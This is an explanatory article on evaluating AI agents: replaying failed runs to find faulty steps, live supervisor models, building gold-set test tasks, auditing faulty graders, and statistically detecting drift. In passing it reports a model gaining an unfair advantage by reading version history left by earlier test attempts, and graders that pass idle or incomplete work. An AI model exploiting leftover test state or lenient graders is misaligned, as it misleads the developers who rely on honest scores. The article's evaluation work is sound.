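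They also tested the rule of always blaming the last step, which had scored well against the labels in Naagarajan and Streif's data. When GPT-6.1 Sol was required to choose the last step, but not a particular action, its score fell by 17.1 points, from +45.2 to +28.1. The last step is sometimes the right choice, however. Across all models, 117 diagnoses chose it without being required to, and the agent then succeeded in 90% of continuations. In these failures, typically only one action was missing at the end.

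### The incomplete refund email

In one of the 62 runs, the agent issued refunds for late deliveries, the last of them at step 42. It emailed the customer at step 43 and finished at step 44. The refunds were correct, and the only fault that the checker found was a missing or incomplete email. The 13 models proposed these corrections:

| Step | Replacement action | Models | Success after correction | Placebo success | Causal repair |
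|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up order O-53716 | 2 | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up order O-13801 | 1 | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund 12.26 instead of 2.66 | 1 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 7 | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | +60 |

The correction at step 42 replaced a correct refund with a wrong one that the agent could not reverse, so every continuation failed. Repeating the original refund kept the payment correct and gave the agent another chance to write the email, which it got right three times out of five. At step 43, the placebo repeated the faulty email, and the agent recovered only once.

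A measure that accepts any step within three of the label, like AgentScope's headline figure, would count both step 42 and step 43 as correct. Yet in replay, acting on one of these diagnoses helps and acting on the other does harm. The scores are rough, though, because with five continuations on each side, a difference as large as 3/5 against 0/5 could be due to chance.

A correction can also work without fixing the earliest cause. In run B, the shop could replace the policy lookup at call 2 or the refund at call 3. Replacing the refund with `issue_refund(26)` might be enough, although an agent that has read an amount of 20 could still put 20 in the email. Canale and Soulis give credit for either correction if it works. That suits an operator who wants to rescue a run, but a developer who wants to prevent the next wrong refund also needs to know about the policy lookup.

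### Do labelled steps matter to the outcome?

Canale and Soulis also used the other models' most common choice of step as a substitute for a label, and scored each model by how often it agreed with that choice. GPT-6 Astra came first, agreeing on 87% of the failures, but was eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.43.

This is weak evidence that agreement and repair are different skills. A correlation of that size among 13 models could be due to chance, and noise in the repair scores would lower it even if the skills were closely related. Repair rankings of the models from two random halves of the failures had an average correlation of just 0.47. Agreement was useful for individual runs, where corrections at the most popular step averaged +48.1 points, compared with +30.5 at other steps.

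Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested labels without proposing any corrections. They restored failed programming runs at many steps and let the agent continue, to estimate V(hₜ), its probability of success given everything up to step t and the remaining budget. The loss at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

In one run, the agent's chance of success was 9 in 32 before a file search at step 6 led it to the wrong part of the code. After that search, it failed in all 32 continuations.

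Four judge models reviewed 47 failed runs of one agent and labelled 162 steps as faulty. For 66% of these labels, the agent's measured chance of success did not drop at the labelled step. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers, which include answers of "no mistake", identified the step where that chance dropped most.

Noise explains some of this. Shen and colleagues measured each label with at least 16 continuations on either side, which is too few to detect a small drop reliably. In simulations, even their full procedure found the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time. Also, in 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for half the loss. The agent's chances declined over several steps, so these runs have no single faulty step for a benchmark to identify.

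Some failures have no faulty step because the agent was likely to fail from the start. *Before the Fall* (2026) compares the probability of failure from a later point in the run with the probability from the beginning. Of 25 natural failures by locally run models, 13 became more likely during the run, 5 were already likely at the start, and 7 gave unstable results.

### Intervening during the run

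A shop would rather stop a wrong refund than explain it afterwards, so Canale and Soulis also tested models as live supervisors. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor was shown the run so far, but not how it would end. It could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run. The test mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that would have succeeded without intervention.

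Four models took both tests. The table compares their causal repair on the 62 failures.

| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Intervention during the run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference was statistically significant. It intervened in all 62 failures, but 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. Its interventions also came earliest, on average less than a third of the way through the run. After reading the right document, the agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

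The live supervisor's smaller choice of steps doesn't seem to explain the gap. In 90% of its valid after-the-fact diagnoses, GPT-6.1 Sol named a step at which a live supervisor could also have acted.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, was one of the two best supervisors. Across all 87 runs, with 5 points deducted for each intervention, it scored +27.5, compared with +29.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and +18.1 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Supervising every irreversible action may therefore be affordable, although this result comes from one simulated environment.

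The false alarms suggest that supervisors did not simply recognise the strongest agent's style and let its runs continue. Supervisors interrupted 18% of that agent's successful runs, compared with 8% of the weaker agents'. They could have used its style as a shortcut because it produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failures.

### What other replay methods change and compare

At the suspected step of a restored run, the agent can *repeat* its original action, *redraw* it by deciding again, or carry out a *replacement* supplied by someone else. Causal repair compares a replacement with a repeat, whereas Shen and colleagues in effect compare a redraw with a repeat.

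In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) redraws the agent's decision and compares the results with the recorded run. Redrawing an early, harmless step also gives the agent new chances at every later decision, so that step can appear responsible. In run B, for example, the agent might happen to choose the current policy after the order lookup is redrawn. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a redraw still makes a statistically clear difference. Causal repair handles the same problem by subtracting the effect of a placebo repeat, which also gives the agent new chances at every later decision.

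*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to produce training labels. A model that knows the correct answer proposes a corrected action for each step, starting with the first, and the earliest step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. The method has no placebo, so a replay that succeeds by chance can produce a false label. If each of ten early steps had a 5% chance of a lucky success, the method would produce a false label about 40% of the time.

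In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) hold a step responsible if any of three proposed replacements leads to success. They report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. This rule also lacks a placebo, and allowing three attempts makes a lucky success more likely. If an agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations without any fix, at least one of three would succeed 62% of the time. For web-browsing tasks, CausalFlow uses a model to predict the outcome instead of carrying out the later steps.

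Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, introduce SymTrace, which restarts the agents' software and returns logged results until it reaches the chosen step. After that, the models and tools run live. They tested it on 536 failed web tasks by teams of agents:

| Attempted repair | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rerun without guidance | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
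| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, with guidance | 1 | 20.15% |

The comparison suggests that a second chance accounts for little of the 20.15%. It can't show how much of the gain came from choosing a better step and how much from the guidance, because the replays from the random and last steps lacked both. Replaying the suspicious step without guidance would separate the two effects.

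One of the successful reruns also shows why success alone is weak evidence of a repair. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. In the rerun, the agent gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said it relied on general historical patterns, since it still lacked the weather records it had failed to find in the original run.

| Method | Change at the step | Comparison |
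|---|---|---|
| Canale and Soulis | One replacement action | Repeating the original action at the same step |
| Shen and colleagues | None; the agent continues from before and after the step | Success rates on either side of the step |
| Shah | The agent decides afresh | The recorded run |
| AgenTracer | A correction by a model that knows the answer | The recorded failure |
| CausalFlow | Up to three replacements | The recorded failure |
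| SymTrace | Guidance at a suspicious step | Random step, last step and complete reruns |

Canale and Soulis write that no earlier replay method they discuss reports a placebo at the same step. *REFLECT* (2026) may come closest. It replays a suspected step with a patch and uses the result to revise its choice of step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) says that REFLECT's tests included placebo and wrong-step controls.

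### Failures with more than one cause

Suppose a refund goes wrong only if the agent reads an outdated policy and then ignores a warning from the refund tool. Correcting either step prevents the error, so someone testing one step at a time would assign full responsibility to each. Shah divides the responsibility using *Shapley values*, which average a step's effect over every combination of the other steps being kept or redrawn.

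If a redrawn step goes wrong with probability q, the run fails with probability q² when the agent redraws both steps, q when it redraws one, and 1 when both stay as recorded. Each step's share is then

½[(q − q²) + (1 − q)] = (1 − q²)/2.

For q = 0.3, that is 0.455 each. In a synthetic test with these values, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases, and it doesn't cover real tools with side effects.

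In the opposite case, a run contains two independent mistakes, either of which is enough to make it fail. Correcting only one still leaves a failed run, so each correction can score zero when tested alone. This probably explains many of the hardest failures in ReplayRCA. Where the checker found three or more kinds of error, the average causal repair across models was +13.4 points, compared with +73.5 where only a refund and an email were missing or incomplete. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

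### When a run can be replayed

Replay requires an environment that software can return to an earlier state. Restoring the shop's database would not bring back money that has already reached a customer, so the shop would need a test copy with a simulated payment service. Outside services can also behave differently the second time. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed each time.

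A restored state can also look correct when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number sequence that determined the tool failures, and restoring it removed every difference. The final outcome was the same in every case, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. A developer should therefore compare a restored run with the original, step by step. ReplayRCA does this by repeating the recorded actions and requiring every result to be identical to the recorded one.

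The computation required also limits replay. ReplayRCA runs ten continuations for a single diagnosis, five with the correction and five without. Shen and colleagues needed about 331 continuations per run to trace where the agent's chances of success fell. That many is practical for checking a diagnostic tool, but not for diagnosing every failed refund.

It is also uncertain how well ReplayRCA's results apply to stronger agents. All 62 failures came from small models, 41 of them from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Canale and Soulis tried to collect more from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed about 92% of the late-delivery tasks. In 210 first attempts, they found only three tasks that it failed repeatedly. When they replayed those runs without a correction, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, so none qualified for the benchmark.

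## Building and maintaining a gold set

Once the shop knows what went wrong in run B, it can keep the task and rerun it on every new version of the agent. A *gold set* is a fixed collection of such tasks, each with a checked answer or success condition.

A public benchmark is also fixed, but its tasks are meant for comparing many models and rarely match the shop's own tools and rules. A model learns from the examples in its training set, so a high score on them may only reflect memory. A sample of live traffic shows what customers want now, but the requests have no checked answers, and the shop can't rerun them under the same conditions.

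### Choosing and writing the tasks

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. A mature agent needs a larger or harder set. The shop can find tasks in its support queue, its bug reports and the checks staff already do by hand before a release.

A task should be clear enough that two experts working separately would give the same verdict on a run. The agent should also be able to work out everything the grader checks. In some tasks, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, accidentally told agents to reach a stated score when the grader required them to exceed it, so the grader marked down models that followed the instructions.

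A reference solution that passes every check proves that the task is solvable. If a strong model fails a task many times and never passes it, Anthropic suspects the task before the model. Software checks alone don't catch every fault. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of 580 tasks in which simulated users express emotions, used replay to validate its reference trajectories. It also used a manual review of every task, which led to corrections in 101 of them. As a further check, a person completed selected tasks that every model had failed.

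The set also needs cases where the agent should not use a tool. When Anthropic tested web search in Claude, it included questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If every question needed a search, a model that always searches would get a perfect score.

Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Shared resources can also lower scores, for example when a server is short of memory and several runs fail together.

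### The refund task as a complete entry

The entry below would turn run B into a test.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Run B, in which the customer received 20 instead of 26 |
| Starting state | Order O-17 delivered late and not yet refunded; current and outdated policies on file; a fixed date |
| Request | The customer asks for the refund due for the late delivery of O-17 |
| Outcome check | One refund of 26 on O-17, no other payments, and one email to the customer that states 26 |
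| Required calls | `get_order(O-17)` and `get_policy(current)`, in either order |
| Forbidden calls | `issue_refund` before both lookups have returned, for another order, or for any amount except 26 |
| Tracked metrics | Tool calls, duplicates, tool errors, tokens and running time, none of which affect the verdict |
| Reference solution | The two lookups, `issue_refund(26)`, `send_email(26)` |
| Owner and version | Refunds team, version 1 |

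The grader needs testing too. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, test graders with runs whose correct verdict is known in advance:

| Test run | Example for the refund task | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The four calls of the reference solution | Pass |
| No action | The agent makes no calls | Fail |
| Near miss | The agent refunds 25, or sends no email | Fail |
| Equivalent | The agent reads the policy first, or looks up the order twice | Pass |

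They also delete one check at a time from the grader. If the verdict on every test run stays the same, no run in the collection was testing that check.

When the right response is to change nothing, an outcome check alone passes an agent that does nothing. A gold-set entry for an order that arrived on time should therefore also require an order lookup and a reply to the customer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) identified a weakness of this kind in τ-bench. Zhang and colleagues measured it in 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. On 23 tasks, an idle agent received full marks. On 33 others, the grader failed an idle agent but caught only 53% of near misses on average, passing at least one in each task.

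### Capability and regression sets

A *capability set* contains tasks that the agent often fails, and developers use it to measure improvement. A *regression set* contains tasks that the agent should already pass almost every time, so a drop in its score suggests that something has broken. Developers can move a capability task to the regression set once the agent reliably solves it, a step Anthropic calls graduation.

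The shop should run a task many times before moving it, because one success doesn't show that the agent passes it reliably. If the shop moved ten tasks that the agent passes 90% of the time, at least one would fail in about 65% of test rounds, even if the agent never changed.

The refund task could begin in the capability set, because the agent sometimes reads the wrong policy. After the shop fixes that fault, it would use the same task to check that later changes don't bring the fault back.

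### TraceDance: turning logged runs into test cases

Writing entries by hand is slow, and some tools have no test environment. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, describe a system that builds test cases from logs and needs no environment, because it tests a single decision:

1. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour, such as repeating a failed call unchanged.
2. A program scans the logs for signs of it in tool errors, arguments and the order of events.
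3. A small language model reads the candidates and confirms those in which the agent really behaved that way.
4. The system cuts each log just before the agent's decision and removes the agent's reasoning.
5. The model under test receives the shortened log and writes the next turn.
6. Three judge models score that turn from 0 to 5 against a rubric, and an average of at least 4 is a pass.

The position of the cut depends on the decision being tested.

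| Decision | Part of the log that the model receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which action to take | Everything before the action | Run B up to the order lookup |
| How to respond to a failure | Everything up to and including the failure | Run A up to the rejected refund of 40 |
| What to claim about the work | The work and its results | Run B up to the refund, before the email |

Min and colleagues had 252,557 logged sessions from Claude Code and from OpenClaw, an agent for general tasks such as messaging and scheduling. From these, their system built 107 small benchmarks with 4,125 test cases. It fulfilled 102 of the 107 requests that it should have been able to fulfil.

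Human reviewers then checked 100 of the cases, with two reviewers per case. Both reviewers confirmed the unwanted behaviour in 84, so a team that uses such a system should expect to discard some cases by hand. The judges' verdicts matched the reviewers' 81% of the time, but a judge that marked every response as a fail would have matched 83% of the time. Cohen's κ was 0.40 between judges and reviewers and 0.31 between the two reviewers. Reviewers agreed with fewer than half of the judges' passes, so the judges were also too lenient.

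Nine models passed 26.7% of the cases on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 33.5%. The average was 67.9% where the model had to write a valid tool call, but 8.1% where it had to check something before continuing. When a background job had failed, models almost never fetched its log before making changes or retrying (0.6%).

These figures don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because every case comes from a point where an earlier agent went wrong. The pass mark is also high. Of the failed responses, 57% avoided the unwanted behaviour but fell short of the rubric in some other way. With a pass mark of 3, the rate for checking first would be 26.8%.

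Grading one turn may also penalise models that would have acted correctly a turn later. Responses that began by writing a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other responses to the same cases. Some of those models might have made the necessary check next. A shop with a test copy of its database can avoid this problem by letting the agent finish the run and checking the outcome.

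### Faulty graders and their error rates

CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, shows how far a score can be from an agent's real ability. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's developers, reports that a change of harness raised the score to 78%. The developers then regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one whose data had disappeared from the web, which raised the score to 95%.

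Some grading errors came from how the developers set the accepted range for each answer. They ran each task three times and allowed for the variation they saw. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a mistake. When the benchmark was new, the best agents scored around 20%, so few came close enough to a right answer for these faults to be noticeable.

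Regrading only the failures can only raise a score, because it misses bad work that the grader passed. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in the graders of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. Of the 158 suspected faults that a second model could not refute, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One grader compared totals without checking which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

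Several audits give error rates. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench's airline tasks lists faults such as wrong answers, answers that break the airline's policy, and past dates that make the requested action impossible. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* cover programming tasks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examines nine benchmarks that require models to apply written rules, including one on US tax returns.

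| Benchmark | Audit | Tasks checked | Faulty | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Princeton HAL | 50 | 48% | Problems in grading or task description |
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | Zhang and colleagues | 146 | 39% | Grader misses inaction or a near miss |
| Agents' Last Exam | Zhang and colleagues | 82 | 33% | Grader passes wrong work or fails correct work |
| DeepSWE | Zhang and colleagues | 106 | 34% | Full marks for an incomplete code change |
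| MCP-Atlas | Zhang and colleagues | 500 | 14% | Model judge changes its verdict on identical input |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 | 59% | Serious problems in tests or description |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 731 | 27% or 34% | Broken task, by agent-assisted or human review |
| RuleArena Tax | Xiao and Cai | 300 | 9% | Reference answer ignores a rule in the tax form |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the audits covered different kinds of faults and used different methods to select tasks. OpenAI's 59% applies only to problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, where faults are probably more common. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, people reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed faults in the rest. Even so, rates around a third in carefully built benchmarks suggest that a team should expect errors in its own first gold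 set.

### Saturation, leakage and outdated tasks

A set is *saturated* when the agent passes every task that can be passed. A saturated set can still show a decline in the agent's performance, but not an improvement. Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests allowed only a single attempt at short problems. The model's gains were on longer tasks, so Qodo built a new set to measure them.

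Faulty tasks make saturation hard to recognise. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would reach about 70%. The remaining 10 points would have to come from broken tasks, perhaps because their tests accept incomplete work.

*Leakage* means that the agent has access to the answers, or that its developers have fitted it to these tasks. A model may have seen a public benchmark during training. Answers in a private set usually leak through the prompt. If the shop adds "order O-17 is due 26" to the agent's instructions as an example, the refund entry no longer tests anything. Hiding some tasks from anyone who tunes the agent reduces leakage. CORE-Bench held back a second group of papers to use once agents passed 80%.

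Tasks also go out of date. If the shop raises its refund for late deliveries to 28, the entry will still run correctly on its stored copy of the old policy, but it will no longer test the rule the live agent must apply. New products and new kinds of complaint may also be missing from the set. Every few months, the shop can compare the set with a random sample of recent requests, add what is missing, and remove tasks that customers no longer bring.

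### Relabelling tasks and keeping scores comparable

People who relabel tasks should know the rules the agent has to follow. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five experienced engineers review each flagged task. The engineers formed their own judgement before reading the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. For the shop, two members of the refunds team could review tasks in the same way, without knowing which version of the agent produced each run.

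*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a useful first step, in which reviewers sort each recorded failure into one of four groups: a real failure by the agent, a correct run that the grader rejected, a broken task, or a case with too little evidence to decide. Only the real failures go on to a diagnosis of what the agent did wrong.

Language models can search for suspicious tasks, but someone still has to confirm what they find. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automatic auditor for agent benchmarks whose findings go to experts for a final decision. Zhang and colleagues ran counterexamples for 70 of their suspected faults in Agents' Last Exam and confirmed 36. Two proved wrong, and most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the test environment.

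The team should review a task when every version of the agent fails it, when a policy or tool changes, and when a new model's score jumps. It should also read a random sample of passing runs, because a lenient grader can pass bad runs that a review of failures would miss.

Corrections can make old scores misleading. Suppose the agent passes 40 of 50 tasks, and the shop then removes five broken tasks that it had failed. Its score rises from 80% to 89%, although the agent hasn't changed. Xiao and Cai distinguish changes that allow old responses to be regraded from changes that require new ones. Applied to a gold set, their rules look like this:

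| Change to the set | What to do with old scores |
|---|---|
| Corrected answer or grader | Regrade the saved runs |
| Changed request, policy or other input | Run the old version of the agent again |
| Removed task | Recompute the old scores, and report the number of tasks before and after |

The shop can regrade a run only if it saved the run's final database as well as its log. It should also record the gold set's version next to every score. Princeton HAL publishes results for both the original 50 airline tasks and the 26 sound ones, so readers can compare new results with either. Sierra included corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks in its τ³-bench release.

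Regrading can change results substantially. One scorer that Xiao and Cai examined deleted decimal points before parsing amounts, so it read $259,487.13 as about 26 million. When they fixed this and an error in how it handled zero, then regraded the same answers, the number accepted for each of the three models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. The ranking of the models also changed.

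## Telling drift from random variation

Suppose the shop's agent passes 45 of 50 gold-set runs in March and 40 of 50 in April. The agent may have got worse, or the fall may be due to chance. An agent with a steady success rate of 85% would show a fall at least this large about 10% of the time. *Drift* is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour or success rate that exceeds ordinary variation between runs. To establish drift, the shop needs enough runs to make chance an unlikely explanation. It then has to find out what changed.

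### Where drift comes from

| Source | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider updates the model or the servers that run it |
| Prompt | A developer adds an instruction to keep replies short |
| Harness | A new release deletes old messages from the context |
| Tool | `get_policy` starts to return last year's policy by default |
| Requests | More customers complain about damaged goods |
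| Context or memory | The agent remembers that a staff member likes speed, and skips checks |

The shop can record the version of its own prompt, harness and tools, but it has less control over the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that providers can change a model's weights, safety policies or servers without changing the address that customers send requests to. The version fields in the shop's log may then stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes.

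### Separating a changed agent from changed requests

A change in what customers ask for can look like a decline in the agent's performance. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of late-delivery requests and 60% of damaged-goods requests. If 80% of requests are about late deliveries and the rest are about damaged goods, the overall success rate is 88%. If the share of late-delivery requests falls to 50%, the overall rate drops to 77.5%, although the agent handles each kind of request as well as before.

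A fixed gold set removes this effect because its tasks stay the same. The shop can compare the gold-set score with the success rate on live requests, which it estimates from a labelled sample.

| Gold-set score | Live success rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The agent changed |
| Steady | Falls | The requests changed, or the live agent's memory did |
| Falls | Steady | The agent got worse at something customers rarely ask for, or the test environment broke |

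The second row has two explanations because gold-set runs normally start from a clean state. An agent that goes wrong only after storing memories for weeks, or late in a long session, will pass those runs. To test whether stored memories are the cause, the shop can run the gold set twice, once with an empty memory and once with a copy of the live agent's memory.

If the gold-set score falls, the shop can restore the March versions of its prompt, harness and tools and run the set again. If the score recovers, one of the shop's own changes caused the drop, and the shop can find which one by restoring the old versions one at a time. If the score stays low, the cause is probably outside the shop, for example at the model provider.

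### How many runs it takes

The number of runs depends on the size of the fall the shop wants to detect and on how often it is willing to be wrong. Suppose it wants to detect a fall from p₀ = 90% to p₁ = 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 90% *power*, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The matching values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 1.282.

If the shop already knows the old success rate from thousands of runs, it only has to test the new version:

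n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 101.

If it has to estimate both rates, each version needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)² ≈ 214.

With 50 runs per version, as in the opening example, the shop has only about a 41% chance of detecting a real fall of ten points. Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, and a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 745 runs per version.

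These figures assume that every run has the same chance of success. In a gold set, the agent almost always passes some tasks and almost always fails others, so the total score varies less between rounds. Somewhat fewer runs are then enough if each version attempts every task equally often, but the result applies only to those tasks.

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If the shop tests an unchanged agent every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. The shop can set a stricter limit for each test, or treat a first alarm as a reason to collect more runs before anyone changes the agent.

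### Stopping early, and a third verdict

If eight of an agent's first ten runs fail, there is little reason to pay for another 90. But applying an ordinary significance test after every run and stopping at the first significant result is unreliable, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. A *sequential test* has stopping rules that account for this repeated testing.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing whether a new version of an agent has got worse, uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test keeps a running total of how much better the results fit an 80% success rate than a 90% one:

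- A failure adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69.
- A success adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12.
- The test reports a fall if the total reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89.
- It reports no fall if the total reaches ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25.

Five failures in a row are enough for the first verdict and 20 successes in a row for the second. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for the test, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. The fixed-size test takes 101. The sequential average is highest, at about 80 runs, when the true rate is near 85%. Bhardwaj's worked example gives lower averages, 52 and 34, but they don't follow from the formulas in the paper. The example's figure of about 100 runs for the fixed-size test is also too low for a comparison of two estimated rates.

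In practice, a test can include only a limited number of runs. If the shop stops each test after 30 runs and the agent still succeeds 90% of the time, only about a quarter of the tests will have reached the "no fall" verdict, and most of the others will have reached no verdict. AgentAssay therefore has three verdicts: pass, fail and *inconclusive*.

The framework applies the same idea to a fixed number of runs. Suppose the shop requires a success rate of at least 85%, and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs. The 95% confidence interval is 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the observed rate is still 90%, but the interval narrows to between 85.1% and 93.4%, so the agent passes.

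An ordinary pass/fail test would have to classify the 50-run result as a pass or a fail, and a team could easily read "no significant fall" as "no fall". In AgentAssay, a person reviews the new version when the result is inconclusive. For an agent that pays refunds, the shop can keep using the old version while it collects more runs.

### Comparing trajectories between periods

A success rate reduces each run to a single yes or no. Logs contain much more, and the shop already has them for live runs, so it can compare the trajectories from two periods without paying for new runs or knowing the right answers. Three comparisons are common:

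- *Tool frequencies.* The shop counts how often the agent used each tool and checks with a chi-squared test whether the shares differ by more than chance. Calls from one run tend to resemble one another, so a test that treats every call as independent will raise too many alarms.
- *Call sequences.* The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Run A, which repeated an order lookup and tried to refund 40, is two insertions away from the reference. Run B, which used the outdated policy, is at distance zero.
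- *Argument distributions.* The shop compares the values that the agent gives for each argument. If the share of policy lookups that request the outdated version rises from 1% to 8%, the agent has started to produce more runs like B.

Only the last comparison would reveal that change, since run B makes the right calls in the right order. That comparison also takes the most work, because free text and order numbers differ in every run. The shop has to choose the arguments that matter, such as the policy version and the ratio of the refund to the order value.

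All three comparisons also depend on the mix of requests. If more customers complain about damaged goods, the agent will use different tools, even if it hasn't changed. The shop can avoid this by comparing runs on the same kind of request, or by comparing trajectories from the gold set.

### AgentAssay's behavioural fingerprints

Bhardwaj combines many such measures into a *behavioural fingerprint*, a list of 14 numbers for each run. The numbers cover the share of calls to each tool, the length and branching of the run, the length and complexity of the answer, the types of action, errors and recoveries, and the cost.

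To compare two versions, the framework averages the fingerprints of each and applies Hotelling's test, which extends the familiar t-test to several measures at once:

T² = [n_b n_c / (n_b + n_c)] × (f̄_b − f̄_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f̄_b − f̄_c).

Here n_b and n_c are the numbers of runs of the old and new versions, f̄_b and f̄_c are their average fingerprints, and S describes how much the measures in a fingerprint normally vary and how they vary together. A difference raises T² more when the measure normally varies little. With a single measure, T² is the square of the t-statistic. For example, if the average number of tool calls rises from 4.0 to 4.5, the standard deviation is 1 and each version has 50 runs, then T² = 25 × 0.5² = 6.25. An unchanged agent would produce a difference at least that large only about 1% of the time.

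A significant result shows that the two versions behave differently, but not that the new one is worse. If a developer stops the agent from looking up the same order twice, the fingerprint will change because the agent has improved. An agent can also get worse with little change in its fingerprint, which doesn't include argument values. A version that always requested the outdated policy could underpay every customer and still have nearly the same fingerprint as one that always requested the current policy.

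Bhardwaj's experiments used 7,605 runs by five models on online shopping, customer support and programming tasks. Every run in the headline comparison passed, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect. Tests of the pass rate therefore had a detection power of 0%, compared with 86% for fingerprints. Bhardwaj had not yet planted faults in the agents, and describes experiments that do so as in preparation.

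The 86% is the share of comparisons in which the fingerprints differed. It can't be read as power in the usual sense, because the comparisons included no known change to detect. If nothing had changed between the groups, all of those differences would be false alarms. The paper gives the figure as 79% and 80% elsewhere. A proper test would plant a fault in some versions, leave others unchanged, and report the alarm rate for each.

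The reported savings need similar care. The sequential test cut the number of runs by 78%, from 100 to 22, but an agent that never fails always reaches the "no fall" verdict in the fewest runs the rules allow. The full system's "100%" saving comes from analysing stored runs, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that a new version still has to produce some runs of its own. The models wrote an average of only about 106 to 561 tokens per run, so the tasks were much shorter than those most agents perform.

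### Simulated drift and measured drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) claims that agents working in teams gradually get worse even if nobody changes them. It reports a success rate of 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones, with the first detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions.

These figures come from 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled the behaviour of teams built on GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, and generated the correct answers as part of the simulation. The limitations section refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months, which could be misread as time spent watching real agents. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often or how quickly real agents drift.

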